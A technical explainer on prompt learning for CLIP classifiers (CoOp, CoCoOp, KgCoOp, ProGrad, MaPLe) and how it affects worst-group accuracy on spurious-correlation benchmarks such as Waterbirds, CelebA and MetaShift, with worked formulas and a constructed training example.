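# Prompt learning for CLIP and its effect on worst-group accuracy

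## CLIP classifiers, groups and worst-group accuracy

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It maps images and text into a shared space, where an image lies close to a caption that fits it. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a short description of each class ("a photo of a waterbird", "a photo of a landbird") and picks the class whose description is nearest to the image. Prompt learning adapts this classifier to a particular task by replacing the hand-written words around the class name with vectors learned from labelled images, while the network's weights stay fixed.

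Sets of labelled images often contain misleading correlations. If most of the waterbirds in a training set are on water, a classifier can score well on that set by relying mostly on the water and hardly at all on the bird. The CLIP classifier with hand-written prompts is not trained on that set, so it cannot have learned the shortcut there, though it may have learned a similar one in pre-training. The question about prompt learning is whether the learned vectors preserve this classifier's robustness or make it rely more on cues such as background and gender. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this, as simple arithmetic shows.

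### From two encoders to a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder, either a convolutional network (ResNet) or a Vision Transformer (ViT), and a Transformer text encoder. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. In each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity between the embeddings of the N real pairs and lowered it for the other N² − N possible pairings. The batch size was 32,768, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

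The measure of similarity is the cosine: scale both embeddings to length one and take their dot product, which gives a number between −1 and 1. To classify an image *x* into one of *K* classes, put each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", run the resulting texts through the text encoder, and keep the embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_K$. Then compute the image embedding $f(x)$ and turn the *K* cosines into probabilities with a softmax:

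$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x), w_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(f(x), w_k)/\tau\big)}$$

CLIP assigns the image to the class with the highest probability. A fixed template of this sort is called a hand-written prompt, and CLIP with hand-written prompts and no training on the task is called a zero-shot classifier. In effect, the text encoder produces the weights of a linear classifier, one vector per class, without using any labelled images.

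The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in cosine. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.25 with "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.23 with "a photo of a landbird". The waterbird class gets 57% at τ = 0.07, the starting value in CLIP's training, and 88% at τ = 0.01. CLIP learned its temperature during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, so τ could not go below 0.01. The most probable class is the same at every temperature, so τ doesn't affect zero-shot accuracy, but it does affect training on these probabilities, because the loss depends on them. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same formula with a default τ of 30. Dividing cosines by 30 would keep every two-class probability between 48% and 52%, so 30 is presumably the multiplier 1/τ, which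 makes τ = 1/30.

Several methods train this classifier while the backbone (the pre-trained encoder in use, such as CLIP ResNet-50 or CLIP ViT-L/14) stays frozen. Prompt learning produces vectors, called soft prompts, that change the text encoder's input. A linear probe learns one weight vector per class from labelled image embeddings and uses no class texts at prediction time. It can only reweight information that the frozen image encoder's embeddings already contain. An adapter still compares image embeddings with class-text embeddings, but first passes them through a small trained network. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which one two-layer network with 128 hidden units transforms the image embeddings and another transforms the class texts.

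### Groups, and the accuracy of the worst one

The standard way to measure reliance on misleading cues comes from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It uses the idea of a spurious attribute, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. For example, waterbirds in the training data usually appear against water, but a gull on a forest path is still a waterbird. A group is the set of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Adding attributes multiplies the number of groups. UrbanCars, a benchmark used in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), has eight groups because it crosses two types of car with two backgrounds and two kinds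 of accompanying object.

Write $D_g$ for the test images in group *g*. The accuracy of a classifier *f* on that group, and its worst-group accuracy (WGA), are

$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y], \qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy is the accuracy over all groups together, and the gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

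The gap should be reported together with the level of accuracy, because a small gap alone doesn't make a classifier good. A coin flip between two classes has an expected accuracy of 50% in every group, and therefore an expected gap of zero. The worst group is the one on which a given classifier has the lowest accuracy, so it can differ between classifiers on the same dataset. For a trained classifier, it tends to be a group with few training images. A zero-shot classifier has no training images for the task, so if it fails on some group, the cause must lie in its pre-training or in the wording of the prompts. Sarridis and colleagues point out that zero-shot use has no task-specific stage that could correct such a bias.

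### Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift

Most of the group evidence on CLIP comes from three datasets, each with two classes and four groups.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| | waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
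| | blond man | 1,387 | 180 |
| | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| MetaShift | cat indoors | 630 | 345 |
| | cat outdoors | 153 | 65 |
| | dog indoors | 402 | 191 |
| | dog outdoors | 635 | 273 |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in a bird-species dataset and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. In each class, 95% of the training birds and half of the test birds appear on the matching background.

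A rule that uses only the background, predicting waterbird on water and landbird on land, is right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0% (1,057 waterbirds on water and 3,498 landbirds on land). On the test set it is right for 2,897 of 5,794 images, exactly half (642 waterbirds on water and 2,255 landbirds on land). It gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. Someone who looked only at its training accuracy would mistake it for a good bird classifier.

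CelebA consists of about 200,000 portraits of celebrities. The task is to separate blond hair from any other colour, and gender is the spurious attribute. Over 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, but the correlation is more lopsided than in Waterbirds because most of the women are not blond. A rule that labelled every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right on only 55% of the training images. A more accurate shortcut is to label only the men by gender, since just 2% of them are blond. A classifier that called every man non-blond and judged women's hair perfectly would make 1,387 mistakes in 162,770 training images, giving it an average accuracy of 99.1% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Blond men are the usual worst group on CelebA, according to Sarridis and colleagues.

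The same counts show a limit of worst-group accuracy as a target, because a classifier can score well on it and still have low precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A classifier that is right on 90% of each CelebA group would correctly label 1,248 men in the training set as blond and wrongly label another 6,687 as blond, so only about one in six of the men it labelled blond would be blond. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, describes this kind of trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision.

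MetaShift needs more caution because the name covers several tasks. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) sorted photographs of 410 kinds of object into 12,868 sets by context, such as "cat with sink" or "dog next to a bench". One task they built from these sets is telling cats from dogs when cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. It had 1,700 training images, of which the minority groups (outdoor cats and indoor dogs) made up 12%, 6% or 1%, and a balanced test set of 576. The counts in the table belong to a later, pre-processed version with a much weaker correlation. In that version, the minority groups make up 30% of the training images, so a rule that used only the setting would be right on 70% of them. Its size also varies between papers, as Yang and colleagues list 2,276 training images instead of 1,820, with the same 874 test images.

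Another cat-and-dog task with the same name has no indoor and outdoor groups. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on robust classification, trains on cats on sofas and beds and dogs with benches and bikes, then tests on cats and dogs near shelves, which are absent from the training set. This task measures transfer to a new context, so its scores should not be compared directly with indoor/outdoor scores.

Small test groups also make the worst-group figure noisy. If the true accuracy on a group is 90%, the standard error from sampling is about 1.2 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds on land, 2.2 for the 180 blond men, and 3.7 for the 65 outdoor cats. When outdoor cats are the worst group, classifying one more image correctly raises the score from 92.3% (60 of 65) to 93.8% (61 of 65), so differences of a point or two on MetaShift deserve very little weight.

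### Two meanings of average accuracy

Average accuracy on Waterbirds can mean two things, because the groups make up different shares of the test set than of the training set. The plain average is the number of correctly classified test images divided by the total. The weighted average weights each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, which estimates accuracy on new images drawn from the same distribution as the training images. Sagawa and colleagues report the weighted average for Waterbirds, while Liang and Zou report the plain average for their balanced cat-and-dog test set.

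For the background-only rule, the weighted average is 95.0% and the plain average is 50.0% on the same predictions, because the two averages weight the groups differently. Landbirds on land count for 73% of the weighted average but 39% of the plain one, while waterbirds on land count for 1.2% and 11%. Worst-group accuracy is the same either way, but the gap between it and the average depends on which average is used.

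We can sometimes infer from a paper's results which average it used. The Waterbirds results in Jiang and colleagues include a linear probe with an average of 97.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 65.9%. If every test image counted equally, the average could not exceed 96.2%, even if the worst group were one of the two small test groups and every image outside it were classified correctly. The average must therefore be weighted. Zhu and colleagues report the same two figures and call the average "in-distribution", which is consistent with weighting. Papers in this area probably copy baseline results from a common source, and a copied row keeps the averaging convention of its source. Averages on Waterbirds are therefore safe to compare only where the convention is clear. The problem is minor on CelebA and MetaShift, because their test groups have roughly the same proportions as their training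 groups.

### Choosing a checkpoint already uses group labels

Training passes over the data many times, and each pass produces a slightly different classifier, called a checkpoint. Researchers usually choose which checkpoint to keep using a validation set, which contains images used for neither training nor testing. Zhu and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Computing this accuracy requires knowing the group of every validation image, which depends on details such as the background behind each bird or the gender of each face. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still depend on them, because researchers use them to choose the checkpoint, and often the learning rate or loss setting, for the final test.

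Papers differ in how openly they report the use of group labels. Jiang and colleagues mark whether each method uses group labels in training and, separately, in validation. In their main comparison, Zhu and colleagues sort methods only by whether they have group labels in the training set, so a method listed as "without group labels" may still use them in validation.

The Waterbirds validation set makes tuning easier. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between backgrounds there too, and they note that a skewed set would make tuning harder and noisier. A practitioner who set aside a random part of the available data would have a skewed set. At training proportions, about 14 of the 1,199 validation images would show waterbirds on land.

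Yang and colleagues found a substitute that needs no group labels and works surprisingly well. It keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy, which for two classes is the lower of the two accuracies. The counts above suggest that it could fail when the validation data is as skewed as the training data. With the skew of the Waterbirds training set, the background-only rule is right on 95.0% of waterbirds and 95.0% of landbirds, so worst-class accuracy would not expose it. On a balanced set, both figures fall to 50%. The CelebA classifier that calls every man non-blond would still be right on 94% of blond people at training proportions. Some datasets have no validation set for choosing a checkpoint. One is BAR, a set of photographs of human actions in typical and untypical places, for which Zhu and colleagues tested the checkpoint from the last training pass.

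## How prompts are learned and what they can change in the classifier

The classifiers that prompt learning can produce partly determine whether it preserves the zero-shot classifier's robustness. The original method, CoOp (Context Optimization), trains vectors only on the text side of CLIP, so its classifiers are simple enough to write down exactly. Later methods penalize differing from the hand-written prompt, make the prompt depend on the image, or add trainable inputs on the image side.

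### From context vectors to class embeddings

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp because the wording of hand-written prompts matters a great deal and takes time to tune. In one example, adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, by more than 5%.

CLIP's text encoder works on vectors. Given "a photo of a waterbird", CLIP splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. These word vectors have 512 numbers in CLIP ResNet-50 and the ViT-B models, and 768 in ViT-L/14. CoOp keeps the word vectors of the class name and replaces those of the surrounding words with *M* trainable vectors. The input for class *k* is

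$$t_k = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_k]$$

where $c_k$ stands for the word vector (or vectors) of the class name. The trainable vectors $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are called context vectors, and together they form the soft prompt. They don't have to match the vector of any real word.

The frozen text encoder *g*, a 12-layer Transformer, turns this input into a class embedding $w_k = g(t_k)$. Classification then uses cosines and a softmax, as it does with a hand-written prompt. For a training image of class *y*, the loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct class a probability close to one.

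Training lowers the average of this loss by gradient descent. Write *z* for the image embedding, and scale *z* and every $w_k$ to length one. The gradient for one image and one context vector is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_m} = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_{k} \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big) \left(\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial v_m}\right)^{\!\top} z$$

The factor $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is negative for the correct class and positive for the others, so a training step moves the correct class embedding towards the image embedding and the other class embeddings away from it, as far as changing $v_m$ allows. The matrix $\partial w_k / \partial v_m$ describes how a class embedding responds to a change in a context vector, and computing it requires backpropagation through the whole text encoder. The encoder's weights therefore affect the gradient, but training updates only the context vectors.

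Zhou and colleagues used 16 context vectors by default and trained on at most 16 labelled images per class. The vectors' initial values made little difference in their tests. With four context vectors, starting from random numbers and starting from the word vectors of "a photo of a" both gave an average accuracy of 72.65% over 11 datasets.

All classes can share one set of context vectors, or each class can have its own. With 16 vectors, a shared context has 8,192 trainable numbers at a width of 512 and 12,288 at a width of 768. Class-specific context multiplies this by the number of classes, so at a width of 512 it has 16,384 for a two-class task and about 8.2 million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues found that shared context was better on average, and that class-specific context mostly did worse with fewer than eight images per class. With more images, class-specific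 context was better on some specialised datasets, such as those of car models and satellite photographs. Class-specific context has no vectors for classes outside the training set, so it doesn't carry over to them in any obvious way.

These counts are small next to CLIP's roughly 150 million parameters, but a linear probe can have even fewer. Image embeddings from CLIP ResNet-50 have 1,024 dimensions, so a two-class probe has 2,048 weights and two biases, about a quarter of what CoOp trains. If CoOp is more constrained than a probe, the reason must be the text encoder between the trainable parameters and the classifier.

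### A linear classifier without a bias term

With two classes, CLIP predicts class 1 when the image is closer to $w_1$ than to $w_0$. Since the cosines are dot products, the rule is

$$\hat{y} = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (w_1 - w_0)\cdot z > 0$$

This is a linear classifier with weight vector $a = w_1 - w_0$, and the temperature does not affect its decisions. With more than two classes, the same rule applies to each pair.

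Radford and colleagues described the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with no bias. CoOp changes only the input to the text encoder, so the description still applies. *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) points out that the image embeddings do not change. A text prompt can therefore only change how much weight each direction of the embedding gets. It can't remove the background from an image embedding or add detail about the bird.

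Every two-class CoOp classifier is therefore also a possible linear probe, with weight vector *a* and a bias of zero. The reverse is not true, for two reasons. One is the missing bias, which forces the decision boundary through the origin. This may be a mild restriction. If the image embeddings of a dataset have a mean μ, then

$$a \cdot z = a\cdot\mu + a\cdot(z-\mu)$$

and the first term is the same for every image, so it acts as a bias. However, CoOp can't set that term independently of *a*, whereas a probe can.

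The other restriction is that $w_1$ and $w_0$ must both be outputs of the frozen text encoder. With a shared context, their inputs must also differ only in the class name. The equations do not show how many directions this excludes. CoOp has more trainable parameters than an image embedding has dimensions, so the parameter count alone does not rule out any direction, but a nonlinear network can still be unable to produce outputs in large regions of its output space.

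An experiment on ImageNet suggests that the restriction affects accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained several classifiers on CLIP ResNet-50 with 16 images per class. The linear probe reached 55.9%, compared with 58.2% for the zero-shot classifier and 63.0% for CoOp. Adding a trainable vector to the text encoder's output instead of its input gave 60.9%. The probe and CoOp are both linear classifiers on a frozen image encoder, so the difference comes mainly from which classifier training finds with 16,000 images. The probe learns every class from scratch, whereas CoOp starts with the class names and what the text encoder associates with them. This helps average accuracy when labels are scarce, but it may not help the worst group, because the text encoder may associate "waterbird" with water.

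More elaborate text prompts often keep the classifier linear. For example, *MSGCoOp* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains several contexts in parallel and averages their cosines for each class. Averaging these dot products with *z* is the same as taking the dot product of *z* with the class's average embedding, so the result is still a single linear classifier.

### Why the background can still matter

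Suppose an image embedding $z$ is the sum of a part that depends on the bird, a part that depends on the background, and a remainder. The score $a \cdot z$ is then a sum of three terms, and the background affects it unless $a$ is orthogonal to the background part, which CoOp does not enforce.

The text encoder can represent backgrounds, because many captions describe them. With class-specific context, CoOp could learn vectors close to "ocean and lake" for one class and "bamboo forest" for the other, and the classifier would then predict the background. This is harder with a shared context, because the prompts differ only in the class name, but it is still possible. For example, the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of the habitat of a waterbird" and "a photo of the habitat of a landbird" plausibly points from land towards water. CoOp could reproduce this wording with about seven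 context vectors.

In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) argue that prompting reduces the risk of overfitting to spurious correlations because the model's weights stay frozen. The derivation gives this argument little support. Freezing preserves what the encoders have learned, but the classifier's direction still comes from the training data. A linear probe also leaves the encoder frozen, yet in Jiang and colleagues' Waterbirds results, the probe's accuracy was far lower on its worst group than on average. Bahng and colleagues' evidence instead concerns test images from new hospitals, regions or cameras, and their prompts beat a linear probe on one of the three datasets. Zhou and colleagues were more cautious about CoOp, writing that training on a specific distribution "risks learning spurious correlations".

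### One training step in a constructed example

A small invented example shows how an ordinary training loss can push a classifier towards the background. Let the label *y* and the background *s* each be +1 or −1, and let the image embedding have just two numbers:

$$z = (0.5\,y,\; 1\,s)$$

The first number is the core part, which always agrees with the label, and the second is the spurious part, which is twice as large. The classifier starts with weights (1, 0.8), as a zero-shot classifier might if it relied somewhat on the background. An image's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Majority images, where the background matches the label, have a margin of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Minority images have a margin of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the classifier gets all of them wrong.

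For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where *m* is the margin. A gradient step on one image moves the weights in the direction $y\,z$, by an amount proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.214 for a correctly classified majority image and 0.574 for a misclassified minority image, about 2.7 times as large. The two groups move the spurious weight in opposite directions.

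If 95% of the training images belong to the majority, the net pull on the spurious weight is 0.95 × 0.214 − 0.05 × 0.574, or about +0.17. The weight goes up even though the classifier already relies too much on the background. If the two groups are the same size, the pull is 0.5 × 0.214 − 0.5 × 0.574, or −0.18, and the weight goes down. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1.

| | Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority margin | Minority margin |
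|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| After one step, 95/5 split | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.53 | −0.42 |
| After one step, 50/50 split | 1.20 | 0.62 | 1.22 | −0.02 |

The core weight rises in both cases, so the classifier learns more about the bird but also relies more on the background. In this example, the spurious weight falls only if minority images make up more than about 27% of the data. A loss that gives the two groups equal total weight has the same effect as balanced data.

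One training step doesn't determine the final classifier. If the core feature always indicates the correct class, then with unlimited training on the 95/5 split, the spurious weight would level off near 1.5 while the core weight kept growing, and the classifier would eventually classify the minority correctly. But if the bird features in the embedding sometimes indicate the wrong class, the background remains useful for lowering the average loss, and the classifier can keep relying on it however long training lasts.

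The example also updates the classifier's weights directly, as a linear probe does. CoOp updates the context vectors, and the classifier moves only as a result. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of $a = w_1 - w_0$ with respect to all the context vectors, then a small step with learning rate η changes the classifier by approximately

$$\Delta a \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_a L$$

A probe would move $a$ by $-\eta \nabla_a L$. The text encoder therefore acts as a filter on the probe's step, and it may pass some directions more strongly than others. If the filter in the invented example leaves the core direction unchanged and multiplies the spurious step by *r*, the resulting step improves the minority margin when *r* is below about a third and worsens it when *r* is above that.

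The robustness of text prompts depends mainly on whether context vectors can change how the classifier treats birds much more easily than how it treats backgrounds. If they can, CoOp should be more robust than a probe trained on the same images. If the treatment of backgrounds is just as easy to change, CoOp should have much the same problem as the probe. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, so only experiments can show which occurs.

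### Penalties that keep the prompt near the hand-written one

Keeping the learned classifier close to the zero-shot one can limit the damage from training. Radford and colleagues had already tried this with few-shot linear probes, by penalising the squared distance between the probe's weights and those from the text encoder. When they tuned the penalty strength, the best value was often so large that the probe was effectively the zero-shot classifier.

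KgCoOp, which Yao, Zhang and Xu introduced in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization* (2023), applies a similar idea to soft prompts. It trains context vectors as CoOp does, but penalizes the distance between the learned class embeddings and those from a hand-written prompt. The penalty is meant to keep the prompt from losing general knowledge, a loss that results in poor accuracy on new classes.

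If training moves each class embedding by at most ε, then $w_1 - w_0$ moves by at most 2ε, and because *z* has length one, no image's score changes by more than 2ε. Any image that the hand-written prompt classifies by a larger margin than this therefore keeps its predicted label, whether that label is right or wrong. The penalty thus preserves the zero-shot classifier's errors along with its robustness.

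The guarantee is also weak in practice because the cosines of different classes can be very close. With the earlier cosines of 0.25 and 0.23, ε would have to be below 0.01 to rule out a change of prediction.

ProGrad, from *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022), restricts the direction of each step instead of the distance from the starting point. It computes two gradients for the context vectors. One, $G_d$, comes from the loss on the labelled images. The other, $G_g$, represents general knowledge, and Wang and colleagues explain that this knowledge comes from the zero-shot classifier's predictions. If the angle between the two gradients is at most 90°, ProGrad uses $G_d$ unchanged. If the angle is larger, it removes the part of $G_d$ that conflicts with $G_g$:

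$$G = G_d - \frac{G_d \cdot G_g}{\lVert G_g \rVert^2}\, G_g$$

To a first approximation, the training step then no longer works against the zero-shot predictions. *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* also derives upper bounds on the errors of CoOp and ProGrad. If pre-training and task data are similar enough, CoOp's bound is at least twice ProGrad's. This doesn't show that CoOp's error is larger, and the bounds are for the error over the whole data distribution, so they give no guarantee for small groups.

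Whether either method helps the worst group depends on how well the hand-written prompt does on that group. In the invented example, an extremely strong penalty would keep the minority margin at −0.30, which is better than the −0.42 after a step of ordinary training but worse than the −0.02 after a step on balanced groups.

### Prompts that depend on the image

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) breaks the linear form by giving each image its own prompt. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, developed it after finding that CoOp's learned contexts did poorly on new classes. A small network, the Meta-Net, takes the image embedding *z* and outputs a shift $h(z)$, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

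$$v_m(z) = v_m + h(z)$$

The Meta-Net has two layers, with a hidden layer one sixteenth the size of its input. On CLIP ViT-B/16, it maps 512 numbers to 32 and then back to 512, using 32,768 weights and 544 biases. With four context vectors of 512 numbers each, CoCoOp trains 35,360 parameters, the figure Khattak and colleagues give. Zhou and colleagues give 34,816, presumably because they left out the biases.

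CoCoOp's main drawback is computing time. CoOp encodes each class prompt once per batch of images, while CoCoOp encodes every class prompt for every image. For a batch of 100 images and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that is 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues trained CoCoOp with one image per batch to limit memory use. Khattak and colleagues used batches of 100 and measured 15 images per second for CoCoOp and 1,353 for CoOp. CoOp's speed advantage can be even larger in use, because its class embeddings are fixed after training and can be stored.

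For two classes, the decision is now the sign of

$$\big(w_1(z) - w_0(z)\big)\cdot z$$

and the weight vector itself depends on the image. If that dependence were roughly linear, with $w_1(z) - w_0(z) \approx a_0 + Bz$ for some matrix *B*, the score would be $a_0 \cdot z + z^{\top} B z$. This contains products of pairs of embedding features, so the weight on a bird feature can depend on the background. A classifier of this kind could learn to look more closely at the bird when the background is unusual. It could also use the background in ways that a linear classifier can't, and ordinary training rewards whichever lowers the average loss.

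*CoPL* (Goswami, Karanam and colleagues, 2023) criticises the Meta-Net for using one embedding of the whole image, including clutter, and for shifting every context vector by the same amount. Its method computes features for separate patches of the image and weights the context vectors differently for each patch. This could help the prompt respond to the bird alone, but the calculation also includes background patches.

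A newer method, VisPrompt, also feeds image patches into the prompt to cope with wrong labels. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, argue that freezing the encoders concentrates all the adaptation in a few vectors, which makes those vectors vulnerable to misleading gradients. VisPrompt therefore relies more on the image and less on the label. Using more of the image does not in itself protect against spurious attributes, because in that case the labels are correct and the background is part of the image.

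### Prompts on the image side

Visual prompts leave the text alone and change the pictures. Bahng and colleagues trained a single frame of pixels, 30 pixels wide, and added it to every image. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the frame has 69,840 trainable numbers. If *u* is the frame and *f* the frozen image encoder, the decision between two classes is the sign of

$$(w_1 - w_0)\cdot f(x+u)$$

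Here the class embeddings are fixed and the image embeddings change. Because the image encoder is nonlinear, the frame shifts each image's embedding differently, and the resulting classifier is generally not a linear function of the original embedding. If the frame shifted every embedding by the same amount, it would only add a bias to the zero-shot classifier.

The results of Bahng and colleagues fit this. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy was 5.1% for the zero-shot classifier, 65.4% for a linear probe and 88.4% for the visual prompt. A change of bias is very unlikely to produce such a gain, and the linear reweighting of the original embeddings that the probe learned didn't match it. Averaged over all 12 datasets, however, the probe was more accurate than the visual prompt, at 83.1% against 78.2%.

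MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), by Khattak and colleagues, inserts two trainable vectors at the input of both the text and image encoders and replaces them with new ones at later layers, up to the ninth of 12. A trained linear layer computes the image encoder's vectors from the text vectors at the same depth, so the two encoders have to adapt together. These linear layers account for nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million trainable parameters. A version that learns the text and image vectors independently has only 31,488.

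Khattak and colleagues also tested a version with learned vectors at several layers of the text encoder and none in the image encoder. That version is still a linear classifier on the original image embeddings, although it may be able to reach more directions than CoOp. The full method is not a linear classifier on those embeddings, because its vectors in the image encoder change them. *ProCAP* (2026) extends this design with attention layers that pass information in both directions between the text and image prompts, while CLIP's weights stay frozen. Unlike CoOp, methods like these can weaken the trace of the background in the image embedding before the classifier uses it. They can also strengthen that trace, which can reduce the average loss on a training set like Waterbirds.

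## Tests on new classes and shifted datasets

Prompt learning's reputation for robustness comes mostly from two kinds of test. In one, researchers train a prompt on some classes and test it on others. In the other, they keep the classes and change the images, for example from photographs to sketches. Neither measures accuracy by group, but both compare a learned prompt with the zero-shot classifier on data that differs from the prompt's training data.

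### Training on half the classes

Zhou and colleagues introduced the base-to-new test together with CoCoOp, the method that shifts the prompt for each image. They split the classes of each dataset into two equal halves and trained the prompt on 16 images from each class in the first half, the base classes. To test the second half, the new classes, they kept the learned context vectors and inserted the new class names. The classifier chose only among base classes in one test and only among new classes in the other. If *B* and *N* are the two accuracies, the summary score is their harmonic mean:

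$$H = \frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls further below it as the two accuracies diverge. The table gives averages over 11 datasets, which range from ImageNet to aircraft models, textures and satellite photographs. The backbone is CLIP ViT-B/16.

| | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
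| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% |
| CoCoOp | 80.47% | 71.69% | 75.83% |

Compared with the zero-shot classifier, CoOp gained 13 points on the base classes and lost 11 on the new ones. It did worse on the new classes of all 11 datasets, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 21 on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. CoCoOp recovered most of this loss but stayed below the zero-shot classifier on seven datasets.

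The comparison somewhat favours the hand-written prompts, because their designers tuned them using all the classes, including those treated as new here. CoOp's lower accuracy on new classes still matters in practice. When Zhou and colleagues made the classifier choose among base and new classes together, CoOp averaged 65.55%, barely above the 65.22% of CLIP with hand-written prompts, while CoCoOp averaged 69.13%.

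### Why learned prompts lose accuracy on new classes

Zhou and colleagues attributed CoOp's weaker accuracy on new classes to its fixed context, which is fitted to the training classes. They expected a prompt that depends on the image to describe each image instead of fitting those classes. CoCoOp's results were consistent with this, but CoCoOp also has many more trainable parameters than CoOp, so they tested on ImageNet whether the extra parameters explained the gain. Increasing CoOp's context vectors from four to 60 gave it nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp but lowered its new-class accuracy from 67.88% to 65.34%. CoCoOp reached 70.43%, so extra capacity did not explain its advantage.

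CoCoOp's advantage over CoOp probably didn't come from conditioning the prompt on the image either. In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept CoCoOp's small network but changed its input. One version, which used the same random noise vector for every image, beat CoCoOp on both base and new classes. With a constant input, the network adds the same shift to the prompt every time, so the trained prompt is as fixed as CoOp's and the classifier is linear again.

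Other inputs did better still. Zhang and colleagues tried the average image embedding of the whole task and then the average for each class. The class averages worked best, but they need images of the new classes, which would not be available in practice. The text embedding of the class name is available, and it performed nearly as well. It gives every class its own context, which a network computes from the name, so it also works for classes outside the training set.

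Zhang and colleagues based their method, CaPT, on this finding. It adds a loss that discourages training from pushing similar classes too far apart. CaPT raised CoOp's new-class accuracy from 69.68% to 73.92% and slightly improved base-class accuracy. Better transfer between classes is no particular reason to expect robustness to backgrounds, because class-specific context can describe each class's usual surroundings.

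CoOp's starting figure in that comparison, 69.68%, is higher than the 63.22% it scored in the original test. Zhang and colleagues trained every method for 10 epochs (passes over the training data), as Zhou and colleagues had done for CoCoOp. CoOp's default with 16 images per class was 200 epochs, or 50 on ImageNet. With the shorter training, CoOp closed about three quarters of its gap with CoCoOp on new classes and lost about two points on base classes. Other settings may also have differed between the two studies, but much of CoOp's poor performance on new classes in the original test seems to come from long training.

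In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) saved CoOp's context vectors after each of 50 training epochs. They used principal component analysis to find the main direction in which the vectors varied during epochs 1 to 10 and during epochs 31 to 50. On four datasets, the inner product of the two directions was between −0.01 and −0.06, so the directions were almost perpendicular.

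Ma and colleagues then trained CoOp again from the same starting point, projecting every gradient onto either the early directions or the late ones. On Caltech101 with one image per class, test accuracy rose and stayed up with the early directions, but rose and then fell with the late ones, much as in ordinary CoOp. They concluded that CoOp learns generalizable features first and spurious features later.

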